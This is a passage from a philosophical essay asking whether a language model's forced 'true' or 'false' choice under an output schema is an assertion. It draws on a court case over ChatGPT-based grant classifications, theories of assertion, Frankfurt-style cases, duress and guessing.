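Much of the information that might have revealed doubtful answers was lost after ChatGPT had replied. The NEH staff had graded the grants they flagged, but Fox's spreadsheet recorded both "low" and "high" ratings as "Yes". A person, not a language model or a decoder, had reduced judgements with more than two levels to a column with two values.

For grants flagged by the staff, the column explaining each "Yes" contained a statement that NEH had identified DEI involvement. For the rest, it contained ChatGPT's explanation word for word, without naming ChatGPT. Michael McDonald, then the NEH's acting chairman, received the spreadsheet without knowing that anyone had used ChatGPT. A reader in that position had good reason to think a person had examined each project.

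The explanations were still useful for checking the answers. On 1 April 2025, McDonald wrote to Fox that projects should keep their funding wherever the stated rationale showed no DEI component. When lawyers later asked about individual entries, McDonald agreed that several rationales did not support the label. One concerned a project to digitise old books with movable flaps, which ChatGPT had linked to DEI because it would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts". If ChatGPT had answered only "Yes", McDonald would have had no rationale to assess. But Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation, so the explanations did not prevent them from acting on weak answers.

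The explanations later became evidence in court. ChatGPT had marked a discussion series about Chinese American veterans "Yes" because recognising their contributions aligned with DEI principles. It had marked the West Texas programme "No" because it focused on veterans. McMahon cited this as evidence that the officials had treated two projects about veterans differently because of race. In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, a commentary on the ruling, Ascher (2026) calls such direct evidence of discriminatory motives extremely rare in constitutional cases. Without the explanations, the plaintiffs would have had to infer the reasons from the pattern of terminations.

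### Who was responsible for the answers

McMahon ruled that the terminations were unlawful because they violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and because DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government had suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification that discriminated against a viewpoint. McMahon rejected this argument because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, chosen the criterion and then adopted the answers as grounds for ending grants. McMahon wrote that when the government adopts an AI system's classifications in its official actions, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

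The officials' use of the answers supported this conclusion. Fox described ChatGPT's output as an intermediary step, but the government couldn't point to any grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. He also testified that he agreed with some of its classifications, including that of a documentary about the slave labour of Jewish women during the Holocaust.

Ascher concludes that language models are tools, and that officials are wrong to treat them as a source of authority. He recommends that agencies use them only where accountable officials can meaningfully check the output. His summary, however, overstates ChatGPT's part in this case. He writes that DOGE adopted its outputs as the basis for terminating more than 1,400 grants, but according to the court papers, some of the terminations were based on the staff's ratings and others on the officials' own review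 of grants that ChatGPT hadn't flagged.

McMahon held that the government wasn't allowed to end grants because they concerned DEI, so it didn't matter whether a given grant did. An "unclear" option, a definition of DEI or a more careful model than ChatGPT could have made the spreadsheet more accurate, but the officials would still have been using it for an unlawful purpose.

Under the ruling, the government is legally responsible for a "Yes" from ChatGPT once officials have acted on it. That responsibility comes from what its employees did with the answer, so McMahon didn't have to decide whether ChatGPT had claimed anything by producing the word.

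## Whether a schema selection fits the main accounts of assertion

The judge in the grants case could hold the government to ChatGPT's "Yes" without asking whether ChatGPT had asserted it. Philosophers disagree about what makes an utterance an assertion, but under most of their theories a forced "true" can be one. Whether it is depends less on the schema than on the speaker and on how people treat the answer.

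These theories separate a proposition from what a speaker does with it, a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* traces to Gottlob Frege and C. S. Peirce. Someone can assert that an odd number of people stood in Trafalgar Square, but can also guess it, suppose it for the sake of argument or ask whether it is so. The claim and the word "true" together supply the proposition but don't determine which of these acts took place. Being short doesn't prevent the output from being an assertion, because a person looking at a passing car can make an assertion with just the words "very fast".

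A model's forced verdict could fall short of assertion because of the schema or because the speaker is a model. We can separate these causes by comparing the model with Nadia, an imagined employee of the fact-checking website, who judges the same claims on a screen with two buttons, "true" and "false". She sees the next claim only after she presses one. Problems that she shares with the model come from the schema or the claim, while those that only the model has come from the speaker.

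### Norms of knowledge and reasonable belief

Williamson (2000), in *Knowledge and Its Limits*, argues that a single rule defines assertion:

assert p only if you know p

Someone who asserts what they don't know breaks the rule but still makes an assertion, just as someone who breaks a rule of tennis is still playing tennis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* quotes Williamson comparing this to giving a command without the authority to give it. So whether the rule applies to an answer is a separate question from whether the answer complies with it.

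Nadia's "true" doesn't meet the knowledge norm for the Trafalgar Square claim, because nobody knows the number. It doesn't meet the norm for the claim about rain in Bergen either, even if past Novembers make ten wet days very likely. Williamson argues that high probability alone is never enough. Suppose someone tells the holder of a ticket in an enormous lottery, "Your ticket did not win", before anyone has announced the result. This is almost certainly true, but the holder can still object on learning that the speaker relied only on the odds. The speaker could properly have asserted that the ticket almost certainly didn't win. Nadia could likewise assert that it will probably rain on ten days, but she has no button for that. The schema causes both failures, since without it she could have hedged or said nothing.

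It is harder to settle whether the rule applies to her answers at all. Williamson gives guessing the answers to a quiz as an example of saying something without asserting it, and choosing between two buttons on a screen seems rather like answering a quiz. One check is whether "But you didn't know that!" would be a fair criticism. It would be an odd criticism of a quiz contestant but a serious one of a website that had published "true" under a claim. Pressing the same button can therefore be a guess in one setting and an assertion in another.

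A model may also be incapable of knowing anything. Williamson thinks anyone who makes assertions must be sensitive to the difference between keeping and breaking the rule, and a model may lack that sensitivity.

Jennifer Lackey proposes a weaker rule. As *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, a speaker should assert something only if it is reasonable for them to believe it, and at least partly for that reason. The speaker doesn't have to believe it. Lackey's example is Stella, a teacher who believes in creationism but tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, because she recognises that the evidence supports this. Lackey considers Stella's assertion proper, so on her account a model's lack of beliefs wouldn't by itself make its assertions improper.

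Given good rainfall records, answering "true" to the Bergen claim could satisfy Lackey's rule. It meets the second half of the rule less clearly, because the records can explain why the model chose "true" over "false", but only the schema explains why it didn't answer "probably".

Other philosophers defend rules that require only truth or only belief. The four rules give different results for the two claims:

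| Assert p only if... | "True" for Trafalgar Square | "True" for rain in Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| you know p | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |
| it is reasonable to believe p | Breaks the rule | Complies, if the records are good |
| p is true | Complies if the number was odd | Complies if it does rain on ten days |
| you believe p | Complies only if the speaker happens to believe it | Complies if the speaker believes it |

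An answer chosen by coin toss would satisfy the truth rule about half the time on the first claim. This is one reason to doubt the rule, which Williamson thinks fits quiz guesses better than assertions.

Researchers have also tested which rule ordinary speakers follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, early experiments by John Turri favoured a knowledge rule, while later ones by Markus Kneer and others favoured a justification rule. Part of the disagreement came from asking what a speaker "should" say, which people can take to mean what would serve the speaker's aims. Kneer's participants judged that a hunch isn't good enough. A guess about Trafalgar Square would therefore be an improper assertion under either rule.

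### Commitment to defend or retract

Robert Brandom and John MacFarlane define assertion by its consequences. For Brandom, asserting something commits the speaker to defend it against legitimate challenges and entitles listeners to claim whatever follows from it. MacFarlane adds that a speaker who can't defend an assertion can refer the challenge to someone whose word they relied on, and otherwise escapes the commitment only by withdrawing the assertion. Marsili's *The definition of assertion* describes as influential the general idea that asserting a proposition involves a commitment to its truth.

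Suppose the website publishes Nadia's "true" about Trafalgar Square and a reader asks how she knows. She can't defend the answer, so she should withdraw it and leave the claim unrated. But the schema that prevented her from abstaining also prevents her from retracting, because her screen offers only "true" and "false". Switching to "false" would assert the opposite, which she can't defend either.

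This doesn't stop her from taking on the commitment, which concerns what readers may demand of her afterwards. The schema restricts only what she can do on the screen. She can still answer the reader by email, and an editor can delete the entry.

A model that returns one JSON object can defend, explain or retract its verdict only if somebody sends the verdict back with a question. Current chatbots would handle that question fairly well. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, observe that advanced chatbots defend, explain and retract their statements to an impressive degree, though far from perfectly. But models will often defend a forced verdict too, so a good defence is weak evidence that the model was committed to the verdict when it gave it.

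Peirce and William Alston understand commitment as liability, meaning that the speaker accepts blame if the statement turns out false. An editor can reprimand Nadia for a careless verdict. It is much less clear what it would mean for a model to accept blame, even if it wrote freely.

The schema also affects how strong the commitment appears. In conversation, "I think" and "probably" reduce the responsibility a speaker takes on. Nadia might have said "probably" about Bergen, but the log contains the same "true" as if she had been certain. The website could label the whole column "best guesses", which would reduce her responsibility for the Bergen answer but understate her commitment to the answers she knew.

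### A proposal to add to common ground

Robert Stalnaker's account starts with what the participants in a conversation take for granted, which he calls the common ground. He represents it as the set C of all possible worlds in which everything they take for granted is true. If P is the set of worlds in which the asserted proposition is true, then accepting the assertion changes C to

C ∩ P

which keeps only the worlds that belong to both sets. A reader who accepts "true" for the Trafalgar Square claim discards every world in which the number was even. If the website's next article takes the odd number for granted, the verdict has done what Stalnaker expects of an assertion, whether or not anyone knew the answer.

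Some of the other claims fail on Stalnaker's account, which requires an assertion to express a proposition that is true or false in every world still in C. An empty claim expresses no proposition. The claim about winged leopards assumes that they exist, and readers have already excluded every world in which they do. If that leaves the claim neither true nor false, no verdict on it can be a proper assertion. Under the two-value schema, both Nadia and a model must still give a verdict.

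Passing Stalnaker's test is weak evidence that a schema selection is an assertion, though. He recognises that conjecturing and assuming also change the common ground, so a forced "true" could pass as a mere conjecture. Participants also need only accept a proposition for the purposes of the conversation, without believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that his model doesn't identify what is distinctive about assertion.

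The change also depends on what readers know about the format. If a note explains that the program must give every claim a verdict, a careful reader may accept only that the program returned "true". This excludes worlds in which it returned "false", but it doesn't rule out that the number of people was even.

On some versions of this account, a speaker has to keep track of what the audience takes for granted. This raises a difficulty for the model that it doesn't raise for Nadia, who knows her readers. When each claim arrives in a fresh request, the model's only information about the readers comes from the prompt and its training.

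### An intention that the audience recognises

Paul Grice analysed what it is for a speaker to mean something, and philosophers have adapted his analysis to assertion. On the adapted version, a speaker asserts p to a listener by intending three things:

1. The listener will believe p.
2. The listener will recognise this intention.
3. The listener will believe p partly because they recognise it.

Nadia can have all three intentions when she presses "true" for a claim she knows to be true and wants readers to believe. The lack of an "unknown" button makes no difference, because she wouldn't have used it. For the Trafalgar Square claim, she may press "true" only to reach the next claim, without caring whether anyone believes this one. She then lacks the first intention, and she answered anyway because the schema didn't let her decline.

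The schema also makes her intentions harder to recognise, because a reader who knows she had to press something can't treat the press as a sign that she wanted to be believed, even when she did.

In free conversation, a speaker can show that they don't know something by saying less than the listener asked for. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone asks where John spends the summer and gets the answer "Somewhere in Canada". The listener infers that the speaker doesn't know where in Canada, because a cooperative speaker who knew would have said where. If a schema listed the provinces and required the speaker to pick one, the listener would get a more precise answer but lose the evidence that the speaker didn't know.

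*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have them. If this is right, a model's answer of "true" isn't an assertion in any output format, including free text.

A schema selection that fails Grice's conditions may still be an assertion, because the conditions may be too strict. A suspect who keeps telling detectives "I wasn't there", with no hope of convincing them, is surely asserting something.

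### Whether models can assert at all

Philosophers disagree about whether any output of a model is an assertion. Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take seriously the idea that some outputs are. First, developers train some chatbots to be informative, so giving true information is arguably part of their function. Second, people complain when a model presents a falsehood as fact but not when it writes fiction on request, which suggests that people distinguish its assertions from its other outputs. Third, chatbots defend and retract their statements much as people do.

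On the other side, a model may not understand its words, may have no beliefs or intentions, and may be poor at tracking what its audience thinks. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) concentrate on its relation to the norms of assertion. As Williams and Bayne report, they hold that a speaker can make assertions only if others can sanction it for breaking the norms, which requires three things:

- Others keep track of its credibility.
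- It is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for it.

Butlin and Viebahn accept that chatbots meet the first condition and that some may meet the second, but see little reason to think that current ones meet the third. They compare chatbots to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough presses of a complaints button. The thermometer responds to criticism but has no interests that criticism could harm. In a 2024 article, Reto Gubelmann likewise argues that models lack the intentions and interests of their own that speech acts require, though he qualifies the claim with "For Now" in the title.

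Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, take nearly the opposite view. They suspect that existing theories of assertion are too closely modelled on human communication, and expect that a more abstract theory could include machines. Their main example, an imaginary program called SmartCredit, is closer to a forced-choice schema than a chatbot is, because it always outputs a number between 1 and 1000 and so can't report that it is unable to rate someone. When it gives a mortgage applicant 550, they find it natural to say that the program "says" she has a low credit score. Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever predict the more abstract theory without developing it.

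Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots make "proto-assertions". A toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!" has some of the abilities that assertion requires and others only in part. They think the same is true of chatbots, although the particular abilities differ.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, discusses another fallback for people who think models assert. They could concede that a model has no beliefs or intentions but hold that its output still passes on knowledge in fundamentally the same way. An announcement over an airport loudspeaker, for example, informs passengers equally well whether an employee or a computer makes it. Almotahari calls this kind of speech "quasi-assertion" and argues against it in four steps:

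1. People normally pass on knowledge by cooperating, which requires a speaker to respect the listener's goals in the conversation.
2. Anyone who shows such respect is owed respect in return.
3. Nobody owes present-day models this respect, so they can't be showing it.
4. Models therefore can't cooperate, and can't pass on knowledge in the way that assertion does.

A critic could reject the second step. A model might adjust its answers to a user's goals well enough to inform the user, even if the user owes the model nothing.

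None of these positions settles the question about the schema. If models can't assert, a model's "true" isn't an assertion by the model in any format, but Nadia's "true" might still be an assertion by her, since she can be given the same schema. The website might also assert the verdict by publishing it under its own name. If models can assert, or proto-assert, we still need to ask whether they do so when they can't decline.

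The schema matters for quasi-assertion too. On that view, a model's output passes on knowledge because some information in the model reliably causes it. A model has no information about whether the number of people in Trafalgar Square was odd, yet the schema forces it to give a verdict. That verdict would fail even as a quasi-assertion, whereas "I don't know" might succeed if the model could reply freely. Marsili suggests that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why intuitions about such utterances conflict.

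### The argument from norms

A forced choice between two answers creates a puzzle for the knowledge rule:

1. A speaker who asserts something without knowing it breaks the rule.
2. Nadia doesn't know that the Trafalgar Square claim is true, and doesn't know that it is false.
3. She can select only "true" or "false".
4. If her selection is an assertion, it breaks the rule whichever button she presses.
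5. She seems to have done nothing wrong.

Either she broke the rule without being at fault, or her selection wasn't an assertion. The puzzle doesn't arise in ordinary conversation, because the rule forbids some assertions but never requires any. As Williamson notes, a speaker can satisfy it by staying silent, which the schema doesn't allow.

Rules often apply to people who can't keep them, so her inability to keep the rule of assertion doesn't show that she asserted nothing. A driver whose brakes fail without warning still runs the red light, and a bankrupt borrower still owes the money. Their inability may excuse them, but it doesn't cancel the rule. Williamson also holds that the rule of assertion isn't a moral one, so breaking it doesn't have to be blameworthy.

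The usual excuse for breaking the knowledge rule doesn't apply to Nadia. Suppose a man says that he has a cat at home, unaware that thieves have just taken it. Keith DeRose would call his assertion improper in the primary sense, because it broke the rule, but proper in a secondary sense, because he reasonably thought he knew. Nadia knows that she doesn't know, so her verdict is improper in both senses. Her excuse has to be that she had no permitted way to comply. Whether this also changes the kind of act she performed is a separate question.

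The argument also depends on which rule governs assertion. Under the truth rule, there is no puzzle about Trafalgar Square, since pressing one of the two buttons would comply with the rule, even if she can't tell which. Under Lackey's rule, the puzzle arises for Trafalgar Square, where the evidence favours neither answer, but not for Bergen.

Even if many selections under a schema break the knowledge rule, they could still be assertions, because Williamson accepts that people often break the rule when they assert things. Better evidence that they aren't assertions would be that nobody involved treats answering without knowledge as a fault. An experimenter who makes an observer say which interval contained a flash wouldn't complain that the observer hadn't seen it, but readers of a fact-checking website would complain if they learned that a verdict was a guess. This is a reason to count Nadia's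 verdict as a faulty assertion if the website publishes it without explanation, and as a guess if everyone who uses it knows how she produced it.

The argument also doesn't apply to claims that Nadia can judge. When she knows that a claim is true and presses "true", she follows the rule, so the puzzle gives no reason to deny that she asserts it. If her other answers are only guesses, the log contains both assertions and guesses, with nothing to distinguish them.

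### Moore's paradox as a test

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly say, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence could be true, since people are often unaware of rain. But asserting the first half presents the speaker as believing that it is raining, which the second half denies.

Williamson finds the same absurdity in "It is raining, and I do not know that it is raining", and the knowledge rule explains why. To follow the rule, the speaker would have to know both halves of the sentence. But if they know that it is raining, the second half is false, and nobody can know something false, so no one can properly assert the sentence.

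We can test a forced selection by adding a denial of belief or knowledge. "It is true, but I don't believe it" is absurd as an assertion, whereas "I picked 'true', but I don't know" makes sense. So picking "true" doesn't seem to present the speaker as believing or knowing the claim.

The comparison is not quite fair, because "I picked 'true'" reports a past act. "I told them it was true, but I don't know" reports a past assertion, and it also makes sense, though it may be embarrassing to admit. A fairer test attaches the disclaimer to the answer itself. The result then depends on the setting, even when the selected word is the same. "True, but I don't know" reads as an honest guess on a quiz sheet, while "True, but we don't know whether it is" would be absurd under a claim on a fact-checking website.

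Zheng and colleagues tested whether language models recognise that the setting matters. They gave 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, sentences based on 200 propositions. One was "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." In one condition, a speaker called Robin sincerely asserted the sentence. In the other, a teacher had asked pupils to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment, so Robin read "The side gate is closed" aloud and added the rest. The models were asked whether what Robin said made sense, and answered yes or no.

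The table shows how much more often the models answered yes in the worksheet setting, in percentage points. The second and third rows are controls.

| Robin's sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |
| "The side gate is closed, but that's okay" | +6 | +15 |

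"It's my turn" wasn't on the worksheet, so Robin was asserting it, and the sentence remained about as odd as before. The worksheet setting therefore made sentences more acceptable mainly when Robin read words out and then disowned them.

Filling in a forced field is partly like reading from a worksheet, because something other than the speaker's opinion helps determine the words. But the worksheet determined the whole line, while the fact-checking schema fixes only the text around the verdict, so the speaker still chooses between "true" and "false". That choice can reflect a belief.

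The experiment doesn't show whether the models' own outputs are assertions. The models judged Robin's sentences, not their own verdicts, and a model could recognise an assertion without being able to make one. They may not even have reached their judgements by thinking about Robin's state of mind. Zheng and colleagues asked them separately what Robin would say in various situations and which situations could lie behind a given sentence. With reasoning switched on, the models accepted 27% to 58% of the situations in which, by their own answers, Robin would never say the Moorean sentence, depending on the model family. The Qwen models and Haiku also mentioned Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning texts, so they may have been applying a rule they had learned about a famous paradox.

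A more direct experiment would have a model judge claims under the two-value schema and then under one that includes "unknown". After each verdict, the researcher would ask in free text whether the model knows the answer. The model might say it doesn't know after answering "true". If it did so much more often on the same claims when "unknown" wasn't an option, it would at least be treating forced and voluntary verdicts differently. The researcher would also ask the question in a fresh conversation, where the verdict couldn't influence the reply.

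## Whether the lack of any alternative stops a selection from being an assertion

If a speaker selects "true" and then admits to not knowing, the obvious explanation is that they had to select something. One might think this settles whether they asserted anything:

1. A speaker asserts something only if they could have refrained from asserting it.
2. A forced-choice schema makes it impossible to refrain.
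3. So a selection under such a schema isn't an assertion.

"Refrain" is ambiguous in this argument. Nadia, the imagined fact-checker with two buttons, can refrain from answering "true" by pressing "false", but she can't refrain from giving a verdict. If the premises are about refraining from a particular answer, the first is plausible but the second is false. If they are about refraining from answering at all, the second looks true but the first needs a defence.

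Hawley (2017), in *Coercion and Lies*, similarly distinguishes making someone say that p from making them say whether p. A torturer who wants a victim to renounce their religion is making them say that p. An interrogator who wants to know where the victim was last night is making them say whether p, and the victim can stay silent, tell the truth or lie. Nadia's screen removes only the option of silence. An enum with a single permitted value would be more like the demand to renounce a religion.

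One reason to doubt the argument's conclusion is that Nadia can still lie. Suppose she knows a claim is true and presses "false" to deceive the website's readers. Most people would call that a lie, and lying is usually thought to involve asserting something. If she can assert falsehoods with these buttons, she can presumably assert truths with them too.

### Acting without an alternative

The first premise resembles a principle about blame, that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that this principle is false. He imagines a man called Jones who decides to do something for his own reasons. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that, and he does it. Frankfurt considers several versions of Jones:

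- One ignores all threats. He is responsible, but he could also have done otherwise.
- Another panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts from fear alone. He isn't responsible for the act.
- A third would have given in to the threat, but in fact acts on his earlier decision. Frankfurt holds him responsible.

A critic can reply that the third Jones could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a man called Black, who watches Jones and will take control of his brain if Jones is about to decide differently from how Black wants. Jones decides the way Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, but he acted just as he would have if Black hadn't been there, and he seems just as responsible. Frankfurt adds that a machine could do Black's job.

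Suppose the website installs such a machine at Nadia's desk. If she is about to leave a claim unanswered, it will make her press a button. The next claim is that Bergen is in Norway. She knows this and presses "true" at once, so the machine does nothing. She couldn't have avoided giving a verdict, but it's hard to see why that should matter. She meant what she said, and if a reader asks how she knows, she can explain.

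Frankfurt was writing about moral responsibility rather than assertion, but the two are related because commitment accounts treat asserting something as taking responsibility for its truth. Hawley finds the same idea in Williamson. She also quotes Richard Moran, who holds that taking on this responsibility expresses a person's freedom and makes sense only if they do it consciously, so he thinks words spoken under hypnosis aren't assertions. But Nadia answers consciously, and Frankfurt's case suggests that a person can act freely enough to be responsible without having an alternative.

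Frankfurt's replacement principle is that people aren't responsible for what they did if they did it only because they couldn't have done otherwise. A matching test for schemas would be that a selection isn't an assertion if the speaker made it only because they couldn't decline. By this test, Nadia's answer about Norway can still be an assertion, but her answer about Trafalgar Square isn't one, because she gives it just to reach the next claim.

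A constrained decoder can work much like Black's machine. The software could draw a token from all those the model might write, keep it if the schema permits it, and otherwise draw again. This gives the same output probabilities as blocking tokens in advance. The software would interfere, by rejecting the first draw, 5% of the time for the earlier rain claim, which has a feasible mass of 0.95, and 95% of the time for the Trafalgar Square claim.

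Real decoders usually block disallowed tokens before drawing, so there is no first draw to overrule. This process is closer to a later variant of Frankfurt's case, in which every neural path to a different decision happens to be closed but Jones never tries one. Critics object that closing every path but one may amount to causing the decision. This objection is weaker against a two-value schema because it leaves two paths open.

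### Do the replies to Frankfurt rescue the argument?

Vihvelin counts Frankfurt's argument among the most influential in contemporary philosophy in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*. Many philosophers, including Vihvelin, have tried to answer it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) sets out the main replies. Most are attempts to show that Jones had an alternative after all. Even if they succeed, they give little support to the argument about schemas.

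One reply is that Jones keeps the general ability to do otherwise, just as a driver stranded in the wilderness without a car keeps the ability to drive. A decoder that blocks the words "I don't know" doesn't alter the model, so by that standard a model that writes those words in free text keeps its ability to decline, and the second premise is false.

Another reply is that Jones does have a small alternative, which philosophers call a flicker of freedom. He could have failed to do the deed on his own, in which case Black would have made him do it. Frankfurt's defenders answer that this is too slight to matter, because Jones wouldn't be doing anything in that case. The alternative is more substantial for assertion, because Nadia can press a button just to get to the next claim, without vouching for anything. So in a sense she can refrain from asserting even though the schema forces her to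 answer, and the second premise fails again.

The third reply is a dilemma. Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, people who think determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones could still have decided otherwise. In language models, the first half of this dilemma applies to free text as well as forced choices, because the prompt fixes the reply in both when the software always picks the most probable token. If a fixed reply can't be an assertion, the model's free-text replies aren't assertions either, and the schema makes no difference.

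Some philosophers hold that nothing counts as an action unless the agent had an alternative. That would support the first premise, but only if pressing "false" counts as a sufficient alternative. Others accept an alternative that the agent had earlier. A drunk man who can't control his temper may still be to blame for a punch, because he could have stayed sober. Nadia could likewise have turned down a job that never lets her say "I don't know". A model had no such earlier choice, so this version of the principle might treat it differently from Nadia.

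### Speech under duress

The lack of an alternative doesn't seem to be enough on its own to stop a selection from being an assertion. Pressure might be, but philosophers disagree about whether duress voids an assertion, excuses the speaker or leaves the assertion intact.

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), Austin distinguishes two ways an act such as promising or marrying can go wrong. In a misfire, the act doesn't happen at all, as when someone already married goes through a second wedding. In an abuse, it happens but is hollow, as with an insincere promise. Austin deliberately leaves duress out of this scheme because it can affect any action, not only speech. He remarks that we may call an act under duress void or voidable, and that duress normally counts as reducing the agent's responsibility, but he doesn't choose between these descriptions. "Voidable" may suit Nadia's case, since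 a voidable act stands until somebody cancels it, and she could cancel a verdict by writing to the readers.

Hawley argues that duress voids assertions, by analogy with gifts and promises. If a robber makes you hand over money, you haven't given it to him, and you may take it back. If he makes you promise more, you typically owe him nothing. In both cases, coercion takes away your power to change what you and others are entitled to do. Asserting something also uses such a power, because it makes the speaker answerable for its truth. Hawley therefore concludes that coerced statements aren't genuine assertions or genuine lies.

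Philosophers disagree about Michael Dummett's example of a Christian whose persecutors make him say something blasphemous that they know he doesn't believe. Tim Kenyon thinks this is no more an assertion than an actor's lines are. Roy Sorensen thinks it is an assertion, and asks why else victims would try so hard not to say the words. Kenyon answers that they care about their dignity and self-determination.

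On Hawley's view, a void act can still be wrong. If my neighbour threatens to spray graffiti on my door unless I pay for the murder of her ex-husband, the money I hand over isn't a gift, but I have still acted wrongly by valuing my door's paintwork above a man's life. Someone who gives a false verdict under pressure may likewise deserve blame without having lied.

One can also argue that a selection made without an alternative is still an assertion. Much work on speech and power examines how power stops people from speaking, according to the abstract of Rachel McKinney's *Extracted Speech* (2016) on PhilPeople, an online philosophy index. McKinney examines speech that power produces. Hawley quotes her definition of unjust extracted speech as speech "that an agent is made to produce that also wrongs her". *Guilty Pleas and Illocutionary Injustice*, a 2025 commentary listed on PhilPeople, applies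 the idea to defendants who plead guilty under coercion. Jennifer Lackey had argued that the coercion makes such pleas defective as speech acts. The commentary replies that they may work perfectly well as speech acts, and that this is part of the injustice, because the plea makes the defendant an active party to their own punishment.

It isn't clear that a schema puts anyone under duress in the relevant sense. A threat works by giving the victim a reason to comply. *Claiming responsibility for actions under duress*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, stresses that coercion by threat, unlike physical coercion, succeeds only if the victim takes part by deliberating. A decoder that blocks "I don't know" gives the model no reason to do anything. It is more like a physical restraint that leaves two words available. Hawley agrees that someone whose hand is physically forced to write "true" asserts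 nothing, but the decoder doesn't force "true" over "false".

Some explanations of why duress voids a promise also don't carry over. David Owens thinks that duress voids a promise only when the coercion wrongs the person, and that parents can sometimes coerce their children without wronging them. A two-button screen doesn't obviously wrong Nadia, who took the job and gets paid for it. Seana Shiffrin thinks a coerced promise can bind if the victim came up with it, but not if the coercer scripted it. Nadia's case is somewhere in between, because the website wrote both answers but she picks one. My neighbour's threat and Nadia's screen differ too much for me to rely heavily on the comparison. At most, the schema seems to excuse Nadia for the verdicts she had no basis for, and she doesn't need an excuse for her answer about Norway.

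The person who applies the pressure may also not be the one who receives the speech. In *Consenting Under Coercion*, Bajaj and Tomlin (2023) defend the view that consent given under pressure from a third party can be partly valid. By analogy, the developer who removed the "unknown" button has little standing to hold Nadia to a guess, while a reader who knew nothing about the buttons has more reason to complain. Hawley would not count the speech as valid for innocent third parties, but thinks their interests affect what the speaker ought to do.

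### The forced pick as a guess

We can also explain what is missing by treating the selection as a guess. Ernest Sosa describes an eye test in which he reads out rows of ever smaller letters. At some point he loses confidence and starts guessing, although he may still be getting every letter right. He is still trying to say the correct letter, which Sosa calls affirming. But he isn't judging, because judging also involves aiming to be right through competence and not just by luck. A quiz contestant who guesses an answer is in the same position, as was the blindsight patient DB when he chose between X and O.

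Guesses can be better or worse. In *Good Guesses* (2022), Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern propose that a good guess trades accuracy against informativeness. The expected value of a guess is

P × J^r

where P is the probability that the guess is true, r is the share of the possible answers that it rules out, and J (at least 1) measures how much the guesser cares about being informative.

For a true-or-false question, "true" rules out half the answers and is worth P√J, while the noncommittal "true or false" rules out nothing and is worth 1. A speaker who is 60% sure should therefore commit to "true" only if J is above about 2.8, whereas one who is 95% sure should do so if J is above about 1.1. A reader can thus infer something about how sure the speaker is from a free guess. Without the noncommittal option, √J appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so "true" wins whenever P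 is above 0.5. A reader can then infer only that the speaker considers "true" more likely than "false".

The effect is larger with more options. Suppose a support ticket has a 35% chance of belonging to the technical department and a 30% chance of belonging to billing, with four other departments sharing the rest. A free speaker could say "technical or billing", which has a 65% chance of being right. On this theory, they should name only the technical department if J is above about 41. An enum of six departments makes them name it even when J is lower, though it is probably the wrong department.

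"True rather than false" can mean either a guess that the claim is true or an assertion that it is more likely to be true than false. In the Trafalgar Square example, nobody has any reason to think that an odd number was more likely than an even one, so the assertion would be unfounded, but there is nothing wrong with guessing between two equally likely answers. If forced picks are all of one kind, it is therefore better to treat them as guesses.

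Forced answers don't all seem to be of one kind. If a lawyer insists that a witness answer yes or no to "Were you in Oslo that day?", a witness who knows the answer and says "yes" is asserting that she was there, and could face a perjury charge if she is lying. Exam candidates also know many of the answers they tick. Readers can't tell which answers the speaker knew, so I think a defender of the guess view can rightly say that readers should *treat* every forced answer as no more than a guess. But that is a claim about what readers can infer, not about what the speaker did.

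People can guess even when they are free not to answer. Austin gives the example of someone who announces that there are fifty people in the next room without being in a position to know. Nobody made them say it, and it has the form of a statement, but Austin would regard them as guessing. In the Trafalgar Square case, Nadia also lacks a basis for her answer. The schema's role is to prevent her from declining to answer.

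The line between guessing and asserting may also be less sharp than this suggests. Ben Holguín argues in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* (2022) that what people think about a question is whatever follows from their best guess. Mandelkern and Dorst argue that speakers can properly assert what they believe in this weak sense. If so, answering "true" to the claim about rain in Bergen could be both a best guess and a proper assertion. One reason to doubt this is that people who have only a best guess tend to say so ("My guess is that..."), and they would have little reason to if a flat statement conveyed the same thing.

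### What a reader may infer

Paul Grice observed that a person can opt out of a conversation, for instance by saying that their lips are sealed. Because speakers normally have this option, an answer not only shows which answer they prefer but also suggests that they were willing to answer and thought they had some basis for it. Klieber (2024), in *Silencing Conversational Silences*, argues that people can also communicate by saying nothing, and that others can prevent them from doing so. A forced-choice schema prevents anyone who answers through it from communicating by silence.

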